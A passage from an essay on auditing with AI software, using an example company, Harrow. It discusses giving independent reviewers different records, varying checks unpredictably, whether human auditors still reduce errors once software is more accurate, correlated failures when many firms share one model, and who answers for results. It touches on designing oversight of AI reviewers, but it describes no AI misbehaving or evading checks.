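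This takes more work than running the same prompt on two models. Someone has to prepare separate sets of records, keep them confidential and settle the disagreements, many of which will have innocent causes. Most of the records also still come from Harrow. If its staff have doctored the payment dates, a reviewer that sees only payment records will accept the false dates. The arrangement therefore works best if at least one reviewer gets material from a bank, a customer or a supplier.

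Checks should also change from year to year, so that knowing how last year's audit worked helps Harrow less. The PCAOB's AS 2301 already calls for auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. Suppose the auditor has four possible tests of the bad-debt estimate and can run only one a year. If only one of the tests would detect Harrow's manipulation, and the auditor picks at random, the chance of catching it is 25 percent in any year and 68 percent over four. Using the tests in a fixed order would guarantee that the auditor ran the right one within four years, but Harrow could predict when and avoid manipulating the estimate that year.

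When an auditor changes a check, the results are harder to compare with the previous year's, and the new test may contain new mistakes, so it makes sense to keep a stable core of checks and vary the rest. Rewording the AI reviewer's instructions achieves little if Harrow can practise on the same model, but Harrow can't use software to rehearse for an auditor who calls different customers or visits a different warehouse.

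### If the software becomes better than the auditor

All of this assumes that human review improves the result, and there is a serious argument that it soon won't. In an invented example, software reviews 1,000 estimates and gets 20 wrong. An auditor then checks all 1,000 and corrects 10 of the errors, but wrongly overrules the software on 30 estimates that were right. That leaves 40 wrong estimates instead of 20, and the company has waited weeks and paid for the second review. As AI improves, the auditor has fewer errors to correct but can wrongly overrule more correct estimates.

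Scale makes the argument stronger. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that people alone cannot keep up with the speed and volume of companies' use of advanced AI systems, and that companies should deploy AI agents to monitor other AI agents, with human oversight. This is hard to dispute for work such as matching invoices, because a person who rechecks 50,000 matches will get bored and make more mistakes than the software did.

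But the example assumes that the auditor has only a second opinion to offer. Suppose instead that the auditor may overrule the software only with new evidence, such as a customer's reply. The auditor might now correct 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrule 5 correct estimates, which leaves 17 errors. Auditors who are less accurate than the software on average can therefore still reduce errors if they have information the software lacks. That advantage shrinks if the firm later gives the software the customers' replies too, and it is then more useful for the auditor to look for a new source of evidence.

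Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors happen together. When one auditor misjudges one company, the damage is mostly limited to that company. If 500 companies and their auditors rely on the same model, and it underestimates bad debts whenever interest rates rise, all 500 accounts will be too optimistic at once. Comparing Harrow with its competitors won't reveal the error, because their accounts contain it too. Human auditors also share biases, since their clients all pay them, so the risk of shared errors is a reason to keep different kinds of checker but doesn't prove that people are safer.

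The other reply is that somebody has to answer for the result. Investors can sue an audit firm, and regulators can fine it or bar a partner from practising. They can't sue, fine or bar a model, and vendors commonly limit their liability by contract. Hohl's statement puts that duty on management however good the software is. A partner can answer for the result without rereading everything, by taking responsibility for choosing the tools, setting the size of the random sample and acting on the results.

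Making someone responsible for an audit does much less good without those powers. If a partner signs 30 audits whose details only software has examined, and has no budget to check a sample, a fine punishes someone who had little chance of finding the error. The fine may persuade other firms to pay for better checks, but it comes too late for investors who have already bought the shares.
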